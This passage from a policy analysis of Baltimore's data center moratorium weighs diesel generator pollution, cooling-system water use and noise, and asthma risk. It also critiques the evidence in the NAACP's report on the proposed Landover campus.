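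Efforts to protect electricity bills could increase diesel exhaust. The People's Counsel wants large data centers either to pay for new capacity or to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. A data center can do that by pausing some of its computing or using batteries, but it could also switch to diesel generators if its permit allowed. The grid often runs short of power on hot summer afternoons, when ozone is already high. To prevent this added pollution, a Baltimore law would need to limit generator use during grid shortages as well as during tests.

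### Noise and water depend on the cooling system

A data center has to move its computers' heat outdoors. Evaporative systems do this by evaporating water. Dry systems use large fans to blow air over sealed coils, so they need very little water but usually more electricity and more fans. Data centers that pipe liquid directly to the chips still have to choose between the two, because the liquid has to be cooled outside.

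The water figures in the public debate often describe much larger facilities. NAACP's *The People's Report* (2026) gives 300,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized data center and up to 5 million for a large one. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water. A data center running at full load and cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore use about 95,000 gallons a day at 10 MW and 475,000 at 50 MW. The 5 million gallon figure would correspond to a data center of more than 500 MW.

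At 300 gallons a day per home, 475,000 gallons is still about what 1,600 homes use. The building would also send salty leftover water, with traces of treatment chemicals, to the sewer. It would add significant demand to an old water system but would not threaten the city's supply in a normal year. Virginia's audit commission found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more. The Council could avoid most of the water problem by requiring dry cooling, but it would also have to deal with the noise.

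Noise is harder to dismiss, because the fans run all night. The Virginia study found that the sound generally wasn't loud enough to damage hearing, but it bothered some nearby residents because it was constant. As an illustration, suppose each outdoor cooling unit produces 70 decibels at a distance of 33 feet. A 10 MW data center has six of them and a 50 MW one has thirty. With no walls or other buildings in the way, the sound would reach a house at these levels:

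| Distance from the equipment | 10 MW data center | 50 MW data center |
|---|---|---|
| 150 feet | 65 decibels | 72 decibels |
| 750 feet | 51 decibels | 58 decibels |

Maryland generally limits nighttime noise at homes to 55 decibels. In this example, only the smaller data center would meet that limit at 750 feet, the distance Baltimore County's draft rules would require. Both would exceed it at 150 feet, a realistic distance in a city of rowhouses. Quieter fans and sound walls could change the result, so the Council would do better to set a noise limit at the nearest home than to rely on distance alone.

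### The NAACP's research

In May the NAACP said its research had guided Mayor Scott's decision to sign the moratorium. It was probably referring to *The People's Report*, which it published in March with the Center for Engagement, Environmental Justice, and Health. The report is about Prince George's County. It criticizes the work of the county's data center task force and focuses on a proposed campus at the old Landover Mall.

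The paper draws on published research, legal analysis, residents' accounts and government screening tools, which rank neighborhoods by pollution, poverty and illness. On one federal index that runs from 0 to 1, the Landover area scored 0.86, in the most burdened category. The NAACP argues that a county should consider the total pollution in such a place before allowing more, and should make developers disclose their water use and cooling systems before approving a project.

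That argument applies well to Baltimore. The report is much weaker evidence of how much harm a data center does. Its air quality section has no measurements or modeling of exhaust from the proposed campus, so it can't be used to estimate how many more people would get sick. It also describes 7.3 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, measured in Loudoun County, Virginia, as if data centers had produced it, but monitors there pick up particles from every source, including traffic. The reading was also below the federal limit of 9, even though the county has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world.

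The report also contradicts itself on two smaller points. The text gives Landover a score of 0.94 on a second screening tool, but the table beside it shows 73.54. The report says Prince George's fails the federal ozone standard, then says the region has recently met it. Neither mistake undermines the case for caution, but the mayor would have needed better numbers to judge the health effects of a particular building.

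The report is hard to apply to Baltimore mainly because of the difference in scale. The Landover campus could reach 820 MW, according to a news report the NAACP cites. That is more than 16 times the size of the hypothetical 50 MW data center and 82 times the moratorium's threshold. The campus would also draw on a water system fed by the Potomac and Patuxent rivers, while Baltimore relies mainly on its own reservoirs.

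The NAACP also points out that expensive electricity can make people ill if they turn off the air conditioning in a heat wave or skip medicine to pay the bill. It reports that 15 percent of Maryland households spend more than 6 percent of their income on energy, a common limit for what is affordable. For those households, the few dollars a month that distant data centers add to their bills may matter more than the exhaust from a data center across town.

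### Air and asthma in Baltimore's neighborhoods

Maryland's air has improved a great deal. According to the NAACP's figures, days with too much ozone fell from 60 in 2005 to 13 in 2024, and days with too many fine particles fell from 20 to one. But earlier studies in Prince George's County, which the report cites, found that pollution near busy roads and a concrete plant could be much worse than regional monitors showed. Baltimore has only a few official monitors, so they could also miss local pollution.

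Curtis Bay is the clearest case of pollution from several sources adding up. In 2023 state environmental officials, university scientists and residents confirmed that coal dust was reaching homes in the neighborhood. Diesel generators would add exhaust to the coal dust and truck exhaust that residents already breathe, even if the generators were a small source by themselves.

Baltimore's rates of emergency visits and hospital stays for asthma are well above Maryland's. They tend to be highest in poor neighborhoods of East and West Baltimore, many of them away from the industrial waterfront. Limiting data centers to industrial land might keep them away from some of the people most likely to be harmed but put them near places like Curtis Bay. To judge which site would be worse, planners would need asthma rates and air measurements for the blocks around each industrial district, not just citywide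 averages, along with a model of where generator exhaust would go.

A state study might have helped answer the energy and environmental questions. According to the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025), in May 2025 Governor Moore vetoed the bill that ordered the study, and legislators overrode the veto on December 16. That left the agencies less than nine months to meet the report's deadline of September 1, 2026. Neither the report nor any of its energy or environmental findings had surfaced by December 5.
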